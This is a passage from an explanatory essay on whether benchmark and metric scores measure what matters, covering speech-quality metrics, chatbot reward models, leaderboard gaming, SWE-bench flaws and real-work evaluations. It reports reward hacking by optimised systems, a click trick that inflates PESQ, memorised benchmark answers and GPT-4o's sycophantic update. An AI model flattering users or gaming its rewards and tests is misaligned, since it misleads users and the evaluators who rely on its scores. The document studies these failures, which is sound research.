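*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to check whether a test measures its intended construct. Face validity means that the test looks like a reasonable measure of the construct, and content validity means that its tasks cover all the important parts. Convergent validity means that scores correlate with tests of similar abilities, and discriminant validity means that they correlate less with tests of different ones. Criterion validity means that scores agree with an outside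 standard, such as a listening test.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) turns two of these checks into mathematics with a latent factor model. In its simplest form,

score of a model on a benchmark = λ × the model's ability + error

with scores and ability on standardised scales. λ is the correlation between the benchmark and the ability. If two mathematics benchmarks have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8 and unrelated errors, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A much lower correlation would suggest that they measure different things.

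A high correlation is harder to interpret because larger and newer models tend to be better at almost everything. A mathematics benchmark may correlate strongly with a history benchmark over a wide range of models, so the discriminant check is more informative among models of similar general ability. WMT's control networks are a practical version of this check. A translation metric should agree with people better than a network that is not given the source text, and GPT-4.1, used as a metric, failed that test at segment level in 2025. DNSMOS failed in a similar way when it gave lower scores to speech with background sound, apparently because it treated sounds in the original recording as noise.

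Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or had no agreed alternative. Only slightly more than half gave evidence that the benchmark measured its target. Just 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

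## Experiments that optimise a system against its measure

Most of the correlations in the earlier sections come from systems whose developers were not trying to raise the score being tested. The correlations may not hold once developers train or select systems by that score. Goodhart's law is the general claim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the quality of recorded speech depends on x, the clarity of the voice, and y, the strength of a fault that listeners dislike but the measure mistakes for an improvement:

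quality = x − y

score = x + y

Suppose quality is x − y and the score is x + y. Among existing systems, x and y are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The covariance of quality and score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and each has a variance of 1.01, so they correlate at 0.98. A developer then trains a new system to maximise the score, which raises x by 1 and y by 5. The score rises by 6, but quality falls by 4. The earlier correlation was real, but it came from systems in which y hardly varied.

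Random error in a measure has a milder effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) consider a score that equals the true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an output with score s is

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

For a score that correlates at 0.9 with quality, the fraction is 0.81, so an output that scores 3 points above average is, on average, 2.43 points better than average. Selecting by such a score still improves quality, but by less than the score increases. Quality can fall only if the measure has a flaw like y that optimisation can exploit.

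### A speech enhancer trained on PESQ

A speech enhancer removes noise from recorded speech. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network with three different goals. The first version minimised the squared error between its output and the clean speech. The second, called the PESQetarian, maximised PESQ. The third maximised PESQ while distorting its output as much as possible, to search for PESQ's weaknesses. Networks cannot learn directly from PESQ's original formula, so the researchers trained with a slightly modified version and tested with the original.

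They tested the networks on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a public dataset of noisy speech:

| Output | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed noisy speech | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian scored 3.82 on PESQ, which would have placed it among the best speech enhancers of its time. But its output scored far below the unprocessed noisy speech on POLQA, the official successor to PESQ.

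Ten audio experts then rated ten of the test recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. For each recording, they heard the three networks' outputs, the clean original and the noisy version in random order. They rated the PESQetarian worst of all, probably because it adds high-pitched artefacts. Of the three networks, they rated the one trained on squared error best. Ten recordings is a small sample, but POLQA, DNSMOS and the signal-to-distortion ratio all support the listeners' ratings.

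The network trained to distort its output learned to add a very loud click at the start of each recording. To test the click alone, the researchers replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with a huge value, 666, and changed nothing else. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on the dataset's public leaderboard in June 2024.

The click works because PESQ first matches the levels of the two recordings, using the sum of their squared samples. The click dominates that sum, so PESQ gets the level of the speech wrong and greatly underestimates the noise. PESQ doesn't detect the click itself because its window function multiplies the first sample by zero. When the training version of PESQ instead estimated the level from the 85th percentile of the squared samples, the click had almost no effect on its scores, which still correlated at 0.97 with those of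 real PESQ. This change would not stop the PESQetarian, which exploits other weaknesses.

PESQ's correlation of about 0.9 with listener scores in Lanzendörfer and Grötschla's tests did not reveal this problem, presumably because the six neural systems tested produced nothing like the click.

### No-reference speech measures as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained an existing speech enhancer further this way. They tried four rewards: DNSMOS, UTMOS, the accuracy of an automatic transcript, and the sum of all three. Then 21 people compared the results in pairs, and the researchers converted the listeners' choices into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead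 means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| All three combined | 1571 |
| Transcript accuracy | 1541 |
| UTMOS | 1494 |
| None (original enhancer) | 1476 |
| DNSMOS | 1335 |

Training on DNSMOS alone made the enhancer worse. The 141-point gap in ratings implies that listeners would prefer the DNSMOS version to the original only about 31% of the time. The order of the other versions is less certain, because 21 people each judged ten pairs, giving only about 210 votes across ten pairings. For example, the version trained on transcript accuracy has a higher rating than the original enhancer but lost 60% of their direct comparisons.

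Some measures are much easier to exploit than others. In *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) trained small networks to raise a measure's score by slightly altering speech. They counted a success when the score rose by more than 0.3 points while at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility, got worse. The average success rate was 90% against NISQA, a no-reference measure that developers often use as a reward. It was 21% against SSL-MOS, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS.

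The higher rate for DNSMOS than for UTMOS fits Berdoz and colleagues' listening test, in which training on UTMOS did no clear harm. But Alavi and Williamson ran no listening test, and the changes that inflated SSL-MOS scores hardly affected UTMOS or DNSMOS scores. Many of the successes may therefore have raised the score while leaving the speech sounding about the same.

### Reward models for chatbots

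Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, so that it can predict which answer people would prefer. They then use its score to train the chatbot or to select its answers. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

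They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. The gold score first rose and then fell, following these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the average gain in gold score over the original language model, in standard deviations of the gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. The coefficient α reflects how much optimisation raises the gold score, and β reflects how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers fitted both coefficients to the data separately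 for each method.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1.2 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and the gain there is 2 × (1.2 − 0.6) = 1.2. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 answers, the gain is only 3 × (1.2 − 0.9) = 0.9, about the same as from choosing the best of 6. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently past its peak. At 1.5 times the peak distance, it keeps 89% of its maximum gain, while best-of-n keeps 75%. But reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, so distances are not comparable between the methods.

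Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results well for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

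One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100, the proxy scored a description of a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Among 30,000, the proxy scored an answer about potholes highest, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and the experiment did not measure the additional gap between its scores and what people want.

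### What later studies changed

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of mathematics problems with known answers, so the fall is in actual accuracy rather than in another model's scores.

The pattern also appears with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training rubric's score and a separate gold score rose together until about step 240 of reinforcement learning. The training score then kept rising, reaching 72%, while the gold score fell from its peak of 31.2%, and by step 600 the model was worse than it had been at step 240. LLM judges have also given high scores to empty answers.

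Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helps, but they found no simple rule for how much. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest achievable gain grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain is proportional to this quantity, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. For their smallest proxy, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a rule based on log M and only 57% for growth in proportion to M. The results therefore firmly support diminishing returns, but the exact formula is uncertain, and nobody has yet tested the rule with human preferences.

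*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy among the best answers, because optimisation concentrates on answers with high scores. This makes it more serious that no-reference audio measures do poorly on the best codecs and that LLM judges do poorly on minor translation errors.

### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also exploit a leaderboard without training on its scores, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors that follow the same bell curve. The highest score will be, on average, about two standard errors too high. A rival that submits a single model of the same quality will lose to the best of the 27 in 27 cases out of 28, because each of the 28 models is equally likely to have the highest score.

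In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they did not release. To test the effect of this practice, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

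Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. But a provider that publishes only its highest score benefits from that noise.

Arena also disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on the amount of variation assumed in the simulation. In its own simulation, based on real Arena data, Arena found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

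The two sides disagree more in their conclusions than in their data. The best of 50 equally good variants scores on average 2.25 standard errors too high, so Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5. The best of 27 would then gain about 10 points. Singh and colleagues' identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11, and the best of 27 would gain about 21 points. More votes reduce the standard error, so the advantage depends mainly on how many votes each variant has received.

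Arena adds that fresh votes after a model's release gradually remove the advantage. If old and new votes count equally, doubling the number of votes roughly halves the advantage. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the score of a model tested before release preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Providers may still test several variants and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had called for every score to be published. Willison, an AI blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first reply ignored this point. He argued that hiding the losing scores encourages providers to game the leaderboard and deprives the public of useful information.

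Variants may also differ in real quality, and Arena considers it a benefit when testing helps a provider find its best model. This is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's eventual users. Singh and colleagues tested how far gains can be specific to Arena by training a model on different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that an LLM judge grades ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that the model would have gained as much with human voters.

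Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes on a fixed set of questions, so choosing the best-scoring variant benefits less from luck than it would if their errors were independent. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants require the same significance threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related variants are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even without allowing for hidden variants.

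A leaderboard's top score tends to be too high even if every developer submits only one model, because the leading model is probably lucky as well as good. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models tied for the lead with 79.2%, which they estimated was 0.9 percentage points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

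### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to check the result with a measure that was not used in the optimisation. Either POLQA or DNSMOS would have revealed the problem with the PESQetarian. But its output scored higher than the unprocessed speech on a standard measure of intelligibility, and the word error rate barely changed, so checking only those two would have shown little sign of the problem.

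Alavi and Williamson's results show the same risk. When they trained an enhancer with SSL-MOS as its reward, SSL-MOS rose by 0.26 points, but PESQ fell by 0.23 and the signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 dB. NISQA rose by 0.34, so if PESQ and the distortion ratio were right, a check with NISQA would have wrongly confirmed the improvement. A held-out measure is most useful when it works differently from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three models from different companies as a check and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree that it is. Each model agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

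Another approach is to combine several measures into one reward, so that an output must score well on all of them. Berdoz and colleagues' listeners preferred the enhancer trained on the combined reward to the original in 71% of comparisons. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) reports that training on DNSMOS alone raised that score implausibly, and that a combined reward reduced the problem. But its reported improvements are in the same measures used in the reward, so Berdoz and colleagues' listening test is stronger evidence.

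Researchers can also repair the measure. Alavi and Williamson retrained SSL-MOS on examples that had fooled it. An enhancer trained on the repaired version lost 0.03 points of PESQ instead of 0.23, but its signal-to-distortion ratio fell almost as much as before. Retraining on randomly altered speech worked about as well. The repair did not protect against other kinds of attack, and it lowered the measure's average rank correlation with listeners on unfamiliar datasets from 0.73 to 0.64.

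For chatbots, developers can collect new preferences during training and update the reward model. If k rounds cover the total distance d in equal steps, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of β d log k, at least up to some maximum number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated updates with a gold model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive updates, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

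Developers can also optimise less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces best-of-n with a random choice that favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of answers, this increased the true reward by about 10% when there were roughly 50 or more answers to choose from. The right amount of randomness depends on where the proxy fails, which developers can learn only by comparing the proxy with a more accurate measure. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of unusual answers, for which the reward model is less reliable.

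Choosing a leaderboard's winner on one set of tasks and scoring it on another can reduce the role of luck. When Xu and colleagues did this on 14 benchmarks, the leader's original score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Their statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a similar method that splits the tasks many times and averages the results. Neither method can detect a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring rule, because the same trick will work on both sets.

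Listening tests revealed the harm in both the PESQetarian and the enhancer trained on DNSMOS, and de Oliveira and colleagues recommend using such tests to confirm automatic scores. Developers can also optimise a system for people's approval. Arena said in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 model on Arena's leaderboard was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025).

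## Benchmark scores checked against real work and released models

People who use AI models for work want code that fits into a project, or a design that a client will pay for. Researchers have begun to compare benchmark scores with the decisions of people who receive such work. Like the EBU's trial of codec chains, these comparisons are closer to actual use than a standard test is, but harder to control.

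### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for AI programming from 2024 until early 2026. Its 500 problems come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the fault. The patch counts as correct only if it passes all of the automated tests, which the model has not seen.

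In a real project, the maintainers decide which patches to merge into the code, and they care about readability, documentation and house style as well as whether the code works. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

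Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not properly solve the problem. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, while the original tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours.

Four patches are weak evidence. Even if half of all patches that pass the tests were good enough to merge, four rejections in a row would happen one time in 16. The reviewers were also METR's own staff. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects, who reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had accepted. METR did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from.

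The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate received an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 points below the test scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below.

METR calculated its margins of error as if the 68% were exact. That figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and a merge rate of 34% could correspond to an adjusted rate from 43% to 63%. The existence of the gap is more certain than its size, because the gap appeared in all three projects.

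The study shows that a patch can pass the tests and still not be one that maintainers would merge. The models may have been able to write mergeable patches, but they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be different today.

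METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a person would need.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
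| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranked second on the tests but tied for last with the oldest model when maintainers judged the code. METR found that its code quality, which the tests do not measure, was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. This mismatch resembles PESQ's bias against neural codecs. But the individual estimates are noisy because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and METR considers only the general finding that the tests overstate performance to be reliable.

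The evidence that test scores also exaggerate progress is weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject working code.

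In one case, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the problem description, so a patch that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails. In other cases, the tests cover several faults, but the description covers only one.

The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated 5% to 10%. METR's maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. These results are compatible with OpenAI's because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model often failed, and those are more likely to have bad tests.

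If those 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so the benchmark would have little room left to distinguish better models. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included information memorized from the project's release notes, which had announced the required change.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, so each had seen some of the material in training. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that the models solved all 31 problems from memory, but memory could account for a large part of such a small increase.

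OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task if the tests are too lenient, or if it guesses or remembers a requirement that the description left out. OpenAI found both lenient tests and incomplete descriptions, so its audit does not show whether the benchmark overstates or understates models' ability.

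Testing models on private code reduces the risk that they have seen the answers. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% on tasks from companies' unpublished code, the best result of eight configurations. Each configuration attempted only ten tasks, eight times each. The repeated attempts make a model's average on those ten tasks more precise, but they don't show how it would do on others.

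### Grading by maintainers' criteria

Cognition, which makes coding agents, built FrontierCode to try to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task.

Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others check that the patch leaves unrelated files alone, or that the model's own tests fail on the original, faulty code, as they should. An LLM judge assesses qualities such as readability. The maintainers marked some criteria as blockers, and a patch that fails any of these scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of all the criteria it satisfies.

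In one task, the model must send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, so a test of its output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line of each long warning would be separated from the rest. The maintainer had classed this as a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

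FrontierCode is still a proxy, because no maintainer reads the patches it grades. Lu and colleagues report far fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but they do not compare FrontierCode's scores with maintainers' decisions on the same patches. METR did make that comparison for SWE-bench Verified. A maintainer might also object to something that the people writing the criteria did not foresee.

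For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers wrote larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Cognition tested eight models on the new version and its predecessor:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
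| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The models' order hardly changed between the old and new versions. The same model came first on both, and the two sets of scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.83. The main exception is SWE-2, Cognition's own model, which fell from third place to sixth. The gaps between models changed much more. Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 7 points to 17, and its score rose from 1.2 times Kimi K3's to 2.6 times.

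In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The share of its patches that pass is at least that high, because a patch that meets every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. Only a review like METR's could show whether maintainers would merge all the passing patches, so 49.1% is not necessarily the share they would merge.

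### Paid projects and a general index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the hired professional's finished work. The agent receives the brief and the files. People then compare its result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the share of projects for which they say yes.

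The evaluators have a reference, as listeners do in a BS.1116 test, but they can accept a result that differs from it. This makes the index a much more direct measure of useful work than a set of software tests. However, it excludes jobs that require talking with a client, and agents cannot revise their work after a complaint.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), too few to rank agents reliably. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With 240 projects, the margins of error are about 6 points for Fable and 5 for the others, so Fable's lead is too large to be due to chance in the choice of projects.

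The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and GPT-6 Astra 169. The index has no natural zero, so the ratio of two scores does not show how much more capable one model is. Fable's 3% higher score is therefore consistent with its completing about twice as many freelance projects as Astra.

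Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the statistical model behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The researchers estimate all three from a large table of published scores. They can stretch or shift the capability scale if they adjust the other values to match, so dividing a capability score of 174 by one of 169 is as meaningless as dividing two temperatures in Celsius.

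The formula shows how much a lead of five points can mean. If a is 0.2, a value chosen here to match the freelance results, five points multiply the odds of success by e^(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7:

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Model at 169 | Model at 174 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| Moderate | 21% | 42% | 21 |
| Nearly solved | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The same lead can look very small or very large, depending on how difficult the tasks are. A buyer who wants to know how many projects an agent will complete needs results from similar projects, because the general index only ranks agents.

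Even the agreement about the order is weak evidence, because two unrelated measures would rank a pair of models the same way half the time. A line or a curve with a free slope can fit any two points exactly, so the match between the formula and the freelance scores does not test the formula. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra also come from different companies and differ in many ways, so either result could depend on something other than general capability, such as how well the agent handles design software.

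On FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 is less than four points behind Fable 5.2, but on the freelance projects it is about 20 points behind. A benchmark of mergeable code is therefore a poor guide to the gap between two models in animation or architecture.

The index scores are also less exact than they look. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, while *The Epoch Brief* gives it 169. The scores probably differ because Epoch AI recalculates the index when it adds results. For the leading models of 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI lists lower and upper bounds about five to nine points apart. When two models have been tested on the same benchmarks, the errors in their scores may partly cancel out, but a lead of five points still calls for caution.

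A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, found a similar pattern in the next version. On their benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. A company that used the overall ranking to choose a model for its programmers could therefore pick a worse one.

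### Work inside one organisation

Epoch AI has also tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, each meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria.

A result that meets 65% of the criteria is not 65% as useful as a finished one. One serious mistake in a research plan may force an employer to redo it, whereas a chart with the wrong font takes a minute to fix. Epoch therefore also asks whether a model's work meets the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered met that standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring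 models on Epoch's index.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are for real work. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that separate new models from old ones, so a high score shows that a model improves on earlier models, not that it matches people. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, an instance of Goodhart's law. Epoch's tasks avoid some of these problems because they require a model to find background information and use the same tools as Epoch's employees.

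The result applies to one research organisation with its own habits and standards. A company with simpler tasks, or one willing to have employees correct the output, might already find the same models good enough. The models had also improved quickly. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job the previous February, the AI failed every task.

Measuring how much AI speeds people up would avoid the need for a grading standard, but it is also difficult. METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in early 2025, when models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. This is clear evidence that a benchmark score should not be read as a gain in productivity. The experiment has since become hard to repeat. In its February progress report, METR (2026) noted that developers were keeping some work out of the study because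 they expected AI to speed it up. If the tasks that benefit most are missing, the study will underestimate the benefit. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task no longer shows how much they get done.

### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes a fault becomes clear only after release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, and it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

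In OpenAI's usual checks, the update did well on automatic evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the automatic evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable results. It went ahead with the release because of those results, and later called this the wrong decision.

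The user trial could not make up for the missing evaluation. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which it believes weakened another reward that had limited sycophancy. People often like answers that agree with them, so both the new reward and the trial favoured agreeable answers. The same problem arose when Alavi and Williamson trained a speech enhancer on one quality measure. That measure and a similar one rose, but other measures showed that the speech had become worse.

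The case proves that a model can do well in automatic tests and a trial with real users and still have a serious fault. It can't show how often this happens, because companies investigate releases that go wrong much more thoroughly than those that go well. OpenAI also identified the cause afterwards, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so the contribution of the thumbs-up reward is an informed guess rather than an experimental result.

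One case also does not show that expert testers are generally reliable. Suppose they feel uneasy about 30 of 100 updates, and three of those 30 turn out badly while all the other updates are good. Blocking all 30 would prevent the three failures but delay 27 good updates. To judge whether preventing the failures justifies the delays, a company would need to record testers' impressions before each release and compare them with what happened afterwards. After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good, and to adding evaluations for sycophancy.

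## Where the comparison between codecs and AI models fails

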